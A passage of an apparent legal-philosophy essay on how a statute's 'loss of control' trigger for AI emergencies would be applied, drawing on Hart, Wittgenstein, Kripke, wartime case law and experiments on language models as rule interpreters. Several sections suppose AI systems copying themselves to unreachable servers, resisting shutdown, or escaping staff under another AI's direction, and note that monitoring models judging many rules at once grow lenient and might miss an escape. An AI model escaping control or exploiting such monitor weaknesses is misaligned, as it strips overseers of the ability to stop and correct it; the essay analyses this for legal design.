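Hart and Fuller relied on their own sense of what people would say, but researchers have since run experiments to find out. Kevin Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) compared people's unaided judgements about which objects are vehicles with the judgements of people given a dictionary definition or data about common usage. People given definitions tended to read the word broadly, while those given usage data tended to favour typical examples. Neither group's judgements reliably matched the unaided ones. The apparent size of the penumbra therefore depends partly on whether people consult a dictionary, usage data or neither.

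Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida tested the Hart-Fuller dispute in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020). Both the text of a rule and its purpose affected whether people thought someone had broken it, and text had the larger effect. Purpose had more influence when the set-up favoured quick, spontaneous answers. If the same is true of officials, they will stray furthest from the words of a trigger when they have to decide quickly, as they would in the emergencies the legislature wrote it for.

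Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, put the same kind of question to 115 people and four language models. They used four rules, including the park rule and a ban on dogs in a restaurant, and varied text and purpose separately. A blind man with a well-trained guide dog breaks the text of the restaurant rule but not its purpose, while a man with a badly behaved monkey does the reverse. People and all four models gave weight to both text and purpose. The models did so even in stories written after their training ended, so they were not simply repeating published answers. Fuller was right that purpose shapes people's verdicts, and Hart was right that the wording matters independently of purpose.

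### Giving the determination to a machine

If a language model reads rules roughly as people do, a government might hope to let it decide whether an emergency trigger has been met, and so keep human judgement out of the decision. Some results look encouraging. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-5 to repeat an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges. In a case about a woman badly hurt in a car accident, the judges had to choose between the law of Kansas, which would cap part of her damages at $250,000, and the law of Nebraska, which would allow the full $750,000. Some judges were given a rule that pointed to the state where the accident happened. Others were given a standard that pointed to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived.

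The judges followed the law, as the experimenters defined it, 52 percent of the time, while GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs. The judges apparently disliked the cap. The law called for it in 46 percent of their cases, but only 31 percent of the judges applied it, and they avoided it more under the standard than under the rule.

GPT-5 was more consistent, but the experimenters had still exercised judgement in deciding what the standard required. Posner and Saran say they are not certain that the standard does require this. A judge who chose Nebraska under the standard may have been using the discretion it gives. GPT-4o, an older model, avoided the cap much as the judges did, so an official who selects the model may also be deciding how the standard is read.

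The wording of a question can also change a model's verdict. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a contractor's cover for "landscaping" extends to installing a trampoline in the ground. They asked about each dispute in nine ways, for instance by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" or by adding a "not". A model gave the same verdict all nine times in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4 did so in 5 of its 138 disputes, though in 68 it gave the same verdict at least eight times. Some of the nine questions contain double negatives that would confuse people too, and the models are now old. *Speaking of Language* finds that the best models in 2026 are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones, though they still occasionally give implausible answers.

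A subtler weakness of newer models is that they often judge a rule differently when they see it alongside others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 500 exchanges between people and AI systems. The models judged whether the AI had broken any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published rules for its own models, first seeing each rule alone and then seeing all 57 together. Seeing them together significantly changed how often the models found violations for 65 to 79 percent of the rules, depending on the model, and almost always made them more lenient. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, found that advice on giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw all 57. All six models became more lenient about a rule against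 an AI pursuing objectives other than those it was given.

That last rule is close to what a trigger for loss of control would have to detect. A monitoring model given an entire statute might miss an escape that it would catch if given only the one condition. Lawyers also read a provision in light of the provisions around it, but they have to say that they are doing so. When the models had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the inconsistency fell in three of the six and rose in two.

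Whoever writes a model's instructions can also change its verdict deliberately. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, asked ten models to predict how a judge would answer the main question in each of 110 divided US Supreme Court cases. The models gave the dissenters' answer 9 percent of the time when they had no information about the judge, and 41 percent of the time when they had an anonymous profile of a dissenting judge's legal philosophy. Hart and Fuller disagreed about how much a rule's purpose should count, so somebody would have to tell an emergency monitor which of them to follow, or leave the choice to tendencies the model learned in training.

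Those habits may favour the government. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with about 250 people on what would be a reasonable amount of 25 things, from a landlord's notice to a delay before trial. The models' answers were broadly in line with people's, but varied much less and favoured the state more. The median person thought ten days a reasonable time to detain an immigrant before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. A legislature that wants a trigger to restrain officials should worry about letting a model with that leaning decide whether the trigger has been met.

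Asking a model what a word means also assumes there is one correct answer, as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues with the example of an ambulance in the park. In the borderline cases Hart called the penumbra, there may be no correct answer until someone chooses one. A model that answers "yes" in such a case has made that choice without showing that there was a choice to make.

Using a machine therefore moves much of the judgement to the people who choose the model, word the question and decide what else the model sees. This can still be an improvement, because they do their work beforehand and others can check it. A government could test a monitor on a thousand invented incidents before the law took effect, which would be impractical with a minister. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) found that models agreed more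 in their judgements of 5,000 real conversations once the researchers had rewritten ambiguous rules or told the models what method of interpretation to use. The paper also notes that the training processes that rely on such judgements have nothing like an appeal court, which a trigger determined by a machine would need.

### Sorting cases of "loss of control"

The minister's trigger can serve as a test if we shorten its condition to "loss of control". Suppose an AI system copies itself to servers that its operator cannot reach and keeps running there despite every attempt to stop it. The operator has lost control on any reading of the phrase. The operator of a chatbot that gives a wrong answer but shuts down on request has plainly not lost control. An official who found otherwise in either case would be making a mistake that engineers could demonstrate.

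The server agent that ran on for forty minutes is in the penumbra, since its operator could still have cut the power. Another borderline case is an agent that obeys every command but spends the company's money for two days before anyone checks. Drafters can foresee such cases and settle many of them. They might define control as the ability to stop a system by an ordinary command within ten minutes. The server agent would then count as out of control, but so would a harmless program that freezes for eleven minutes.

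A laboratory might deliberately let a system ignore commands inside a sealed computer to study its behaviour. Like the memorial truck, the experiment arguably fits the words of the rule, but a shutdown would serve no purpose. The minister can say so openly and let the experiment continue.

An unforeseen case might involve a company that has put one AI system in charge of another. The supervised system does whatever its supervisor tells it, and neither responds to the staff. Whether the supervised system has escaped its operator's control depends on whether an AI system can be an operator. The drafters assumed that operators were people or companies, so they never considered this question or decided whether AI systems had to be under human direction or could be directed by another AI system. More examples in the statute would probably not have helped, since the drafters would have chosen them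 with the same assumption in mind.

Hart wrote that in such a case "we" make our aim more definite. Bix points out that this treats the people who make the rule and those who apply it as the same group, which they seldom are. Here the legislature made the rule, but the minister who wants to use the power would be making its aim more definite. One remedy is to let the minister act at once in such a case, but have the order lapse after a couple of weeks unless the legislature confirms that this is what it meant.

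## The pupil told to add two and the regress of interpretations

A legislature that confirms what it meant by "control" has to do so in words, and someone then has to apply those words to the next case. Suppose the legislature adds that an operator has control of a system if an employee can stop it. The minister may then have to decide whether a contractor counts as an employee. Another clause could settle that, but someone would have to apply its words to new cases too.

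Philosophers call this a regress. Its general form is:

1. Nobody can apply a rule without first interpreting it.
2. An interpretation is itself a rule, since it tells people how to apply the original one.
3. So nobody can apply the interpretation without first interpreting that, and so on without end.

If lines 1 and 2 are both true, nobody has ever applied a rule. People do apply rules, so at least one of those lines must be false, but it is hard to say which without explaining how people know what a rule requires.

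### Kant on judgement

Immanuel Kant gave a version of the regress in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He defined judgement as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. He argued that logic cannot provide general instructions for this, because each instruction would be another rule that people would need judgement to apply. He concluded that judgement is a "peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A physician, a judge or a ruler may know many excellent rules, and even teach them well, but still stumble when applying them.

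For Kant, then, a skill stops the regress. He thought people misapply rules either because they lack natural ability or because they have had too little training on examples and real cases. A drafter cannot change people's natural ability but can arrange training. Kant thought examples sharpen judgement, but he also thought that they seldom fit a rule exactly and that people who rely on them may stop trying to understand the rule in general terms.

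*Kant's Conception of Reflective Judgment* points out that Kant confined this argument to general logic. He thought philosophy could specify in advance how a few basic concepts, such as cause, apply to experience, but "loss of control" is not one of those concepts.

In *Hart avec Kant* (2009), the American law professor David Gray Carlson uses Kant to argue against Hart that officials must recognise a law as law before they can follow it, and that if they are free, no rule can make them do so. He concludes that Hart's core of plain cases disappears, and that it is "penumbra all the way down". Kant's point about judgement, at least, does not remove the core. An official at the park gate needs judgement to recognise a bus as a vehicle, but can still have no doubt that it is one.

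### The pupil

Ludwig Wittgenstein's version, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), uses a case that should be even plainer than the bus. A teacher has taught a pupil to write out number series and has tested him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the series "+2" past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but the pupil does not understand. He thought this was what the teacher wanted, and says he went on in the same way.

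Repeating the old examples won't help, because they all stop at 1000 and the pupil agrees with every one. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil naturally takes the order as we would take an instruction to add two up to 1000, four up to 2000, and six after that. He compares the pupil to someone who, when we point at a thing, looks from our fingertip towards our wrist.

The teacher might insist that he meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000, but he probably didn't think of that step, or of the step from 1866 to 1868, when he gave the order. He might say instead that he meant the pupil to write the next but one number after every number, and that all the steps follow from this. Wittgenstein replies that this sentence raises the same question, because the teacher and the pupil disagree about what follows from it at 1000. He remarks that it would be "almost" more correct to say that every step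 needs a new decision than that it needs a new intuition.

On its own, that remark sounds like Schmitt's claim that every legal decision contains something the norm did not supply, but Wittgenstein later wrote, "When I obey a rule, I do not choose."

The pupil raises a more radical problem than open texture does. Hart's official hesitates over a toy car but not over a bus. The pupil goes wrong in a case nobody would consider borderline, following an order that contains no vague word. Defining "add 2" more exactly would not solve the problem, because he could misunderstand the definition too. If he cannot be shown to be wrong, Hart's core of clear cases is no more secure than the penumbra of doubtful ones, and neither is a trigger stated only in numbers.

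### Plus and quus

In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's remarks into a direct challenge, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5, because what you have always meant by "plus" is another function, quus:

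- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50, but 68 quus 57 is 5, because 68 and 57 are not both less than 57. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that your memory is perfect. He asks what makes it true that you meant plus and not quus, when every calculation you have ever done fits both.

If you say that you learned to add by counting two heaps together, the sceptic will reply that by "count" you meant "quount", which gives different results for large heaps. Another answer, that you meant plus because you are disposed to give the sum, faces three objections. Some numbers are too large for anyone to be disposed to add them. People can also be consistently disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who always forgets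 to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions determined what she meant by "plus", 28 would be the right answer. Finally, the sceptic asked what you should answer, and a disposition is only a fact about what you will answer.

The sceptic concludes that nobody has ever meant anything by any word. Kripke did not believe this, and called it "insane and intolerable".

### Ways to stop the regress

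Wittgenstein gives his own reply in section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. If we can make every action fit a rule by some interpretation, we can also make every action conflict with it, and then it no longer makes sense to talk of fit or conflict. He takes this as a sign that we have misunderstood something. We keep offering one interpretation after another, each of which satisfies us for a moment, although "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". He proposes to use the word "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another.

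So Wittgenstein rejects line 1 of the regress. People follow a signpost because they have learned to react to it in a certain way, and because there is a custom of using signposts. If someone keeps asking them to justify what they do, their reasons run out, and they can only say that this is what they do.

Kripke grants the sceptic that no fact about a person considered alone makes it true that they mean plus. But he replies that we are entitled to say they do if their answers agree with ours often enough. A grocer who hands over five apples when we ask for five means five by "five", as far as anyone needs to know. If someone had lived alone since birth, we could not say that they had made a mistake, because whatever seemed right to them would be right.

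The philosopher Simon Blackburn objects that a community is in the same position as a lone individual. Its members together have done only a limited number of sums, so their answers also fit both plus and some function like quus. And if whatever seems right to a hermit is right, then whatever seems right to the community is right too. Kripke, however, claimed only that agreement entitles us to say what someone means. The objection would be decisive if he had defined the correct answer as the one most people give.

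Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, two Oxford philosophers, thought that Kripke had misread Wittgenstein. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they called the sceptic's position "conceptual nihilism" and said that it refutes itself, since the sceptic needs meaningful words to state it. They agreed with Wittgenstein that following a rule is a practice, but argued that a practice needs only regular repetition, which one person alone on an island could manage.

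McDowell (1984) also thinks Kripke overlooked the second half of section 201. If understanding a rule always means interpreting it, we must either go on interpreting for ever or suppose there is a final interpretation that nobody could interpret further. He regards this final interpretation as a myth, and avoids the choice by denying that understanding is interpretation. Unlike Baker and Hacker, he thinks a person learns to follow a rule by joining a communal custom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we can still ask what makes one way of using a word correct, even if we never mention interpretation.

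Whether a hermit could follow a rule matters little for triggers, because an emergency law has to let companies, courts and other officials check what the determiner has done. To do that, they need a shared way of applying the law.

The British philosopher Crispin Wright reaches a similar point by examining the syllogism. On what he calls the modus ponens model, someone follows a rule by combining it with a premise that the circumstances call for it, much as the minister combines the statute with the finding that a system has escaped. They must be able to recognise those circumstances without relying on the rule. The model works for a statute but not for the most basic uses of words, because people would need to have the concepts before they had any language, an idea Wright thinks Wittgenstein discredited. So people can argue by syllogism that a system has escaped, but at some point they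 have to use words without deriving that use from a further rule.

### The dispute in legal theory

In the 1980s the American legal scholars James Boyle, Mark Tushnet and Charles Yablon used these arguments to claim that legal rules never compel a judge to reach a particular result. Arulanantham's *Breaking the Rules?* (1998) reconstructs their reasoning that legal rules are not fixed because they consist of words, whose meaning is never fixed. They still thought that judges' decisions could be predictable. No court will execute a jaywalker, for example, but they attributed this to judges' moral and political outlook rather than to the rule. If they are right, a minister's findings could be perfectly predictable even though the statute played no part in determining them.

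Brian Langille, Gene Smith and Andrei Marmor replied that this reverses Wittgenstein's view. In *Revolution without Foundation* (1988), Langille argues that Wittgenstein's philosophy is opposed to scepticism about law. Marmor holds that learning to follow a rule means mastering a technique, and that a custom of using the rule in a particular way connects it to what people do. Arulanantham adds that the legal scholars he has read on both sides wrongly took Kripke to endorse the sceptic's conclusion.

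Brian Bix's *Wittgenstein and legal determinacy* (1991) argues that the nature of language makes law neither radically indeterminate nor completely determinate, and that Wittgenstein has only modest direct use in legal theory. His essay in a 1992 collection, *The Application (and Mis-Application) of Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations to Legal Theory*, gives one reason. Wittgenstein used "rule" in a much broader and more basic sense than lawyers do, which included any standard that applies to an indefinite variety of cases. Nearly everyone also agrees at once about Wittgenstein's examples, so Bix doubts that they teach us much about hard cases.

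Arulanantham thinks that Wittgenstein's criticism carries over to law but his solution does not. In arithmetic we can say "this is simply what I do", because nobody outside philosophy asks for more. But the state enforces a court's decision, and the person who loses is entitled to reasons. Being told that the judge was brought up to see things that way won't satisfy them, especially if they were brought up differently.

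This is a good objection to defending a disputed judgment by pointing to custom. But Arulanantham leaves aside simple laws such as stop signs, and a trigger can have both a simple part and a contentious part. If a minister shuts down a company's system, the company can fairly demand reasons for the finding that the system caused twelve deaths, but the minister can give no useful further reason for thinking that twelve is at least ten.

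The article *Bewitched by Language* warns that a theory of meaning brought from philosophy into law may prove either disastrous or banal. I expect it to be banal when the trigger is a bare number.

### Two officials count the dead

Suppose a trigger requires at least ten deaths. An AI system that runs a city's traffic signals fails, and twelve people die. Two officials, Ruth and Tom, count the dead separately. Ruth counts twelve and concludes that the trigger has been met. Tom counts as she does for any group of up to nine, but answers five for any larger group. No earlier incident killed more than nine people, so their reports have matched until now. Tom reports five deaths, concludes that the trigger has not been met, and says he counted the same way as before.

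To correct Tom, the drafter could define the number of deaths as the last number reached when counting each dead person once. Tom accepts the definition, counts each person once in his own way, and gets five again. The drafter could then add an annex showing groups of one to a hundred strokes, with the right number under each. That would correct Tom's count of the twelve, but he could still answer five for a group of a hundred and one.

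A machine would not get rid of the problem. Wittgenstein noticed that we talk as if all of a machine's future movements were already inside it, and forget that its parts may bend, break or melt. If a counting program shows 5 after twelve deaths, someone has to say that it has gone wrong, and they can do so only because people know how to count without it.

In a real ministry, this would cause little trouble. Ruth would ask a third person to count, that person would also get twelve, and Tom's superior would take him off the job. Nobody would treat Tom's report as a rival reading of the statute. A recount would also work if Tom were only pretending, to avoid a shutdown.

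Officials who count in the same way can still disagree over whether to include a man who dies of his injuries eight months later, or a patient who was already dying when the ambulance got stuck. These are ordinary legal questions that officials can argue about with reasons, and the regress does not make them any harder.

The example supports a weak form of the application claim. Even Ruth's finding depends on her training in a way of counting that other people share, and the text does not contain that training. But she did not choose to make the answer twelve, and it would be odd to call her finding an exercise of power.

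This does not support the relocation claim. If there were five deaths whenever Tom found that there were five, he could never be mistaken, so he would not be applying the condition at all. Schmitt might accept that, since his sovereign does not apply a norm either, but he would still have to show that some official is in that position. He cannot use the regress to show this, because it applies equally to Tom, Ruth and everyone who checks their work. Schmitt's own test in 1912 was whether another trained judge would have decided the same way, which is closer to Kripke's answer than to Schmitt's later theory of the sovereign.

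### Events nobody has seen

People have counted the dead for thousands of years, but they have much less practice in judging whether an AI system has escaped control. Some of the emergencies that legislators worry about have never happened. If applying a rule depends on a shared practice, there may be no practice to rely on the first time one of them occurs.

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that there cannot have been only one occasion on which someone obeyed a rule, which seems to make this problem worse. But he also says that he could invent a game that nobody ever plays, and questions only whether this would be possible if mankind had never played any games. Similarly, people can follow a new trigger the first time if they already know how to use the words in it.

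How well officials know how to apply a condition depends on the condition. They can count deaths the same way whatever the cause. To decide whether an AI system caused the deaths, they can draw on the practice of courts and accident investigators, who have long dealt with faulty machines, though rarely with ones that make plans. The term "loss of control" is borrowed from driving and flying. Its use there helps with an agent that ignores a stop command, but not with one that copies itself to another computer, because vehicles don't do that. When one AI system supervises another and neither responds to the staff, officials have little precedent to follow.

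One way to find out whether a practice exists is to ask trained people the same question separately because, as Arulanantham says of judges, people who agree after talking it over may not have shared a judgement to begin with. Wittgenstein similarly says that we call a procedure "measuring" partly because its results are fairly constant. If three laboratories examine the same system and give three different answers about whether it has escaped control, they do not yet have a way of measuring that. A legislature that learned this before passing the law could choose a different condition or admit that it is leaving a choice to whoever makes the determination.

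Officials can also build up a practice, as Kant's remarks on training suggest. They could work through invented incidents with engineers, argue over the answers and keep a record. Blackburn's objection has some practical force here, because agreement on fifty exercises is compatible with more than one way of judging the next case. This hardly matters in arithmetic, where people who agree about small sums almost never disagree about larger ones, but it matters with AI because the next case may involve a kind of system that did not exist when the officials did the exercises.

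Whoever decides such a case does more than apply the condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher George Wilson holds that what we mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". If he is right, the first official to find that an AI system has escaped control will partly settle what the phrase means for later officials. This gives the official real power, but less than a sovereign has, because other people can refuse to apply the phrase in the same way. A statute could make refusal easier by requiring the official to publish reasons for the first finding, and by barring anyone from citing that finding as a precedent until a court has reviewed it.

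## Officials whose finding is final: Hart's scorer, militia call-ups and wartime detention

If a court reviews an official's finding that an AI system has escaped control, the court decides what "escaped control" means. A higher court could review that ruling, but appeals have to end somewhere, so every legal system leaves some findings that nobody can overturn. The relocation claim is most persuasive for these findings.

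Two centuries before Schmitt, Benjamin Hoadly, Bishop of Bangor, made the argument in *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ*, a sermon he preached before George I in March 1717. He said that whoever has "an absolute Authority to interpret any written, or spoken Laws" is the true lawgiver, rather than the person who first wrote or spoke them. The American jurist John Chipman Gray, who often quoted this, defines the law of a state in *A Realist Conception of Law* as the rules its courts lay down to determine legal rights and duties. In his view, a statute is only a source from which courts make law.

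The argument has three lines:

1. A law has an effect only when somebody interprets and applies it.
2. If nobody can overturn an official's interpretation, the law has whatever effect that official gives it.
3. So that official, and not the legislature, decides what the law is.

Suppose a shutdown law requires ten deaths and makes the minister's count final. If nine people have died but the minister counts ten, the minister can still order the shutdown, and the company has to obey. This can happen even if the law's wording is precise and we accept that people can follow rules.

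Hoadly aimed his remark at churchmen who claimed authority over other people's consciences, and did not think it applied to governments. He argued that Christ had not intervened since giving his law, so any interpreter whom Christians had to obey absolutely would be ruling in Christ's place. Human legislators can see what is happening and take back the interpretation of their laws, so Hoadly concluded that they are still properly the legislators. This exception fits an ordinary statute, which a parliament can amend within weeks, better than an old constitution whose writers are dead and which is very hard to amend.

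### The scorer's mistake

Hart answers Hoadly and Gray in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* with an example from sport. In many games, players can do without an official scorer because they apply the scoring rule themselves and usually agree. Suppose they then appoint a scorer, whose rulings are final, to settle disputes quickly. The official score is now whatever the scorer says, but the scoring rule has not changed and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the scorer has made a mistake.

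Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. That scorer cannot make a mistake, because no other rule determines what the score should be.

A ruling is final if nobody may overturn it, and infallible if it cannot be wrong. A cricket scorer's rulings are final but not infallible. In the game Hart calls "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer says it is, the rulings are both, although Hart thinks it may be better to say that the question of error has no meaning there.

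Players in the two games also do different things when they state the score. A cricketer who says "that was no run" is unofficially applying the same rule as the scorer. In scorer's discretion, the cricketer could only be predicting what the scorer will say. Similarly, engineers might say that the minister was wrong because the system stopped when they told it to. If they can mean more by this than that they failed to guess the minister's answer, then the law contains a condition separate from the minister's finding.

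So line 2 of the argument is true if "effect" means what happens to the parties, but line 3 does not follow. Hart's reply depends on plain cases, since a scorer can be plainly wrong only if the rule plainly covers something. The reply also raises a difficulty for Gray, because nobody could tell a court's decision from a private person's opinion without rules that give judges their authority, and new judges find those rules already in place.

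Hart concedes that scorers may be drunk or cheat, and that no set of rules can provide a remedy for every breach. A few plainly wrong rulings do not stop a game from being cricket. But if they become frequent and the players accept them, the players are now playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". Judges could change a legal system in the same way by ceasing to treat even the clearest statutes as binding. Hart adds that this possibility doesn't show that the change has already happened, just as promises bind people now even though everyone might one day stop keeping them.

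Counting mistakes works for a scorer who makes hundreds of rulings in a season. A government might use an emergency trigger only once in ten years, so it would be hard to tell an isolated mistake from the rule no longer binding officials. How other people react is a better sign. Hart holds that a rule binding judges exists only if most people in the system would treat a breach of it as wrong and criticise it seriously. If a minister plainly misapplies a trigger and nobody in parliament, the courts or the civil service objects, even that one case is worrying.

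A more practical objection is that recognising that a final order was mistaken does not help the company that lost its system to it. The distinction between a final decision and an infallible one helps only if someone can respond to the mistake, for example by overruling the decision later, dismissing the official or amending the law. How much it helps depends on how courts have treated officials who claimed their decisions were final.

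### Private Mott and the president's finding

A 1795 act of Congress allowed the president to call out the state militias whenever the United States was invaded or in imminent danger of invasion. In August 1814, during the war with Britain, the governor of New York called up part of the state's militia at the president's request. Jacob Mott, a private, did not report for duty. In 1818, after the war had ended, a court martial fined him $96, and a deputy marshal named Martin seized his goods to pay the fine. Mott sued to recover them and won in the New York courts. One of his objections was that Martin had not alleged that the president had found an invasion or any other emergency the law required.

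The US Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Justice Joseph Story accepted that Congress had given the president a limited power, but held that only the president could decide whether the emergency had arisen, and that his decision bound everyone else. The Court refused to review his finding. Martin did not have to plead that the emergency had existed, because that would have allowed a jury to decide whether it had.

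Most of Story's reasons were military. Soldiers must obey quickly in an invasion, and if a general could dispute the president's finding, so could every private. Officers who obeyed could face ruinous lawsuits. The president might also rely on secrets or on evidence that fell short of legal proof.

Story added the broader principle that when a statute lets someone use a power on their own opinion of certain facts, that person is the only judge of those facts. The principle is sensible but fits the 1795 act badly. Congress let the president judge how many militiamen to call up, but the condition for calling them was an invasion or the imminent danger of one, with no mention of anyone's opinion.

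Even so, Story's president resembles Hart's cricket scorer, whose ruling is final but can be wrong. Story wrote that the president had to act on his belief about the facts, and he relied on frequent elections and a watchful Congress to deal with abuse. If the president's finding had been infallible, voters would have had no abuse to punish. A president who called out the militia knowing that no enemy was near would break the law, although Private Mott would still have to report for duty.

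The facts of the case also made it easy to trust the president. British troops burned Washington on 24 August 1814, between the two orders under which the governor called up the militia. The Court did not have to consider an absurd finding. The challenger was a soldier who had disobeyed orders, and Story's worries about discipline apply much less clearly to a state government or a company that goes to court.

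### "Has reasonable cause to believe"

Britain's Regulation 18B, made at the start of the Second World War, let the Home Secretary detain someone if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that the person was of hostile origin or associations and that it was therefore necessary to control them. On 26 May 1940 the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, signed an order against Jack Perlzweig, who used the name Robert Liversidge. The order repeated the words of the regulation and gave no facts. Liversidge sued from Brixton prison for false imprisonment and asked what the reasonable cause was.

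In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), four of the five judges in the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary did not have to tell Liversidge why he had been detained. They read the condition of reasonable cause as requiring only that the Home Secretary believed in good faith that he had such cause. Lord Maugham reasoned that whether a person needed to be controlled was a matter for the executive, and that the Home Secretary could act on hearsay and confidential reports that a court might never see. He added that the Home Secretary answered to Parliament, and had to report every month how many people he was detaining and how often he had rejected the advice of the committee that heard their objections.

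Lord Atkin dissented. He argued that "If A has a broken ankle" cannot mean "if A thinks that he has a broken ankle", and that other people can check a reasonable cause just as they can check an ankle. English courts had long decided whether police constables had reasonable grounds for an arrest. Elsewhere in the wartime regulations, the drafters had written "if satisfied" or "if it appears" when they wanted to leave the decision entirely to a minister. The first version of Regulation 18B, issued in September 1939, also used "if satisfied", but the government changed the wording in November.

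On the majority's reading, that change made no difference to what a court could review. Maugham replied that the first version was an imperfect draft, and that the new words might remind the Home Secretary to consider the grounds personally. That is possible, but it is a weak reason to treat two phrases as equivalent when the government had just replaced one with the other. Atkin said the only authority he knew for the majority's method was Humpty Dumpty, who claims in *Through the Looking-Glass* that a word means whatever he chooses it to mean. Humpty Dumpty in effect claims the same power over the meaning of words that the scorer has over the score in a game of scorer's discretion.

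Atkin's test would still have left the Home Secretary considerable discretion. A judge would ask whether the Home Secretary had reasonable grounds for his belief, without deciding whether the belief was right. If he had reasonable grounds to believe that a man was of hostile origin, the detention would be lawful even if the man later proved to be purely British. The court could sit in private, and the Home Secretary could keep his informants' names secret.

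Atkin applied this test to two men. He would have ordered the government to give its reasons to Liversidge, who had received none. But he agreed that Benjamin Greene should lose his appeal. Greene had received six paragraphs of allegations about his links with Germany, and the Home Secretary had sworn that the allegations came from reports by responsible people. So even the strictest judge in the case asked for a statement of grounds that a court could assess, which an honest minister can usually provide.

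The later history of the case supports Hart. Lord Neuberger (2015), in *Reflections on the ICLR Top Fifteen Cases*, recounts that Lord Reid called the majority's decision "very peculiar" in 1964, and that Lord Diplock said in 1979 that Atkin had been right and the majority wrong, though perhaps excusably at the time. The 1941 ruling was therefore mistaken, even though it was final because Liversidge could not appeal it. Gray might answer that the law was whatever the majority laid down until later judges changed it. But Diplock said that the earlier judges had misread the regulation, which makes little sense if the regulation meant only what they said it meant.

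According to Neuberger, the government had released Liversidge by July 1943, and the Law Lords took another 36 years to say that Atkin was right. That was much too late to help Liversidge, but it helped people who challenged later governments.

### Which forces are "regular"?

The current American law on calling up the National Guard, the states' part-time military force, descends from the act that Mott disobeyed. It lets the president take control of Guard members if there is an invasion or rebellion, or a danger of one, or if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". President Trump relied on this last condition in California, Oregon and Illinois in 2025, and all three states sued, according to the online law journal Just Security.

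The administration cited *Martin v. Mott* to argue that no court could review the president's finding. In June 2025 the federal appeals court in the California case rejected that argument, but held that judges must defer heavily to the president and ask whether his assessment was within a range of honest judgement. It found that he had probably met this standard. Unlike Story, the court was willing to examine the basis for the finding, but it did not decide the facts afresh.

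In the Illinois case, the president called up 300 members of the state's Guard on 4 October, and Guard members from Texas followed the next day, according to the U.S. Supreme Court (2025). The government said violent protests at an immigration processing site in Broadview, near Chicago, were preventing federal officers from doing their work. A district judge blocked the deployment on 9 October, and the appeals court kept it blocked but let the Guard remain under federal control. Both courts rejected the claim that the protests amounted to a rebellion or the danger of one, GBH (2025) reports.

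On 23 December the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in *Trump v. Illinois* to leave the block in place. The case depended on the meaning of "regular forces". The government said the phrase covered civilian officers such as immigration agents, while Illinois said it meant the US military. Law Dork's *Supreme Court, on a 6-3 vote, rejects Trump's effort* reports that the justices preliminarily adopted the military reading. Marty Lederman, a law professor who represented neither side, had argued for that reading in a brief.

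The Court's reasoning then ran as follows:

1. The president may call up the Guard under this condition only if he is unable to execute the laws with the regular forces.
2. The regular forces are probably the regular US military.
3. So the condition probably applies only where the military could lawfully execute the laws.
4. The Posse Comitatus Act, a law of 1878, forbids the military to do so unless the Constitution or Congress has authorised it.
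5. The government had identified no such authority for Illinois.

The government's evidence was mostly about whether immigration agents could cope with the protests, which on this reading was the wrong question. Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted with the majority but wrote separately, relying on a narrower point. According to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Trump v. Illinois*, he thought the statute required the president to find that the regular military was unable to execute the laws, and the president had not yet done so.

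The Court left open how far judges may review a president's findings of fact, and did not need to decide how violent the protests had been. A court can accept an official's account of what happened and still decide what the condition means. This kind of review would suit AI emergencies because judges would not need to see the evidence, much of which may come from classified reports or a company's confidential tests, but it would not help if the official had invented the facts.

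The ruling was preliminary, and three justices dissented. At the end of December the president announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but said the federal government might return in a "stronger form". On 12 January 2026 Illinois filed a *Motion seeking summary affirmance and vacatur of partial stay pending appeal* (2026), which asked the appeals court to uphold the district judge's order and lift the partial stay that had kept the Guard under federal control.

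### What gives a determiner power

The wording of the condition makes the first difference. A legislature could begin the minister's trigger in any of three ways:

- if an AI system has escaped its operator's control
- if the minister has reasonable cause to believe that an AI system has escaped its operator's control
- if the minister is satisfied that an AI system has escaped its operator's control

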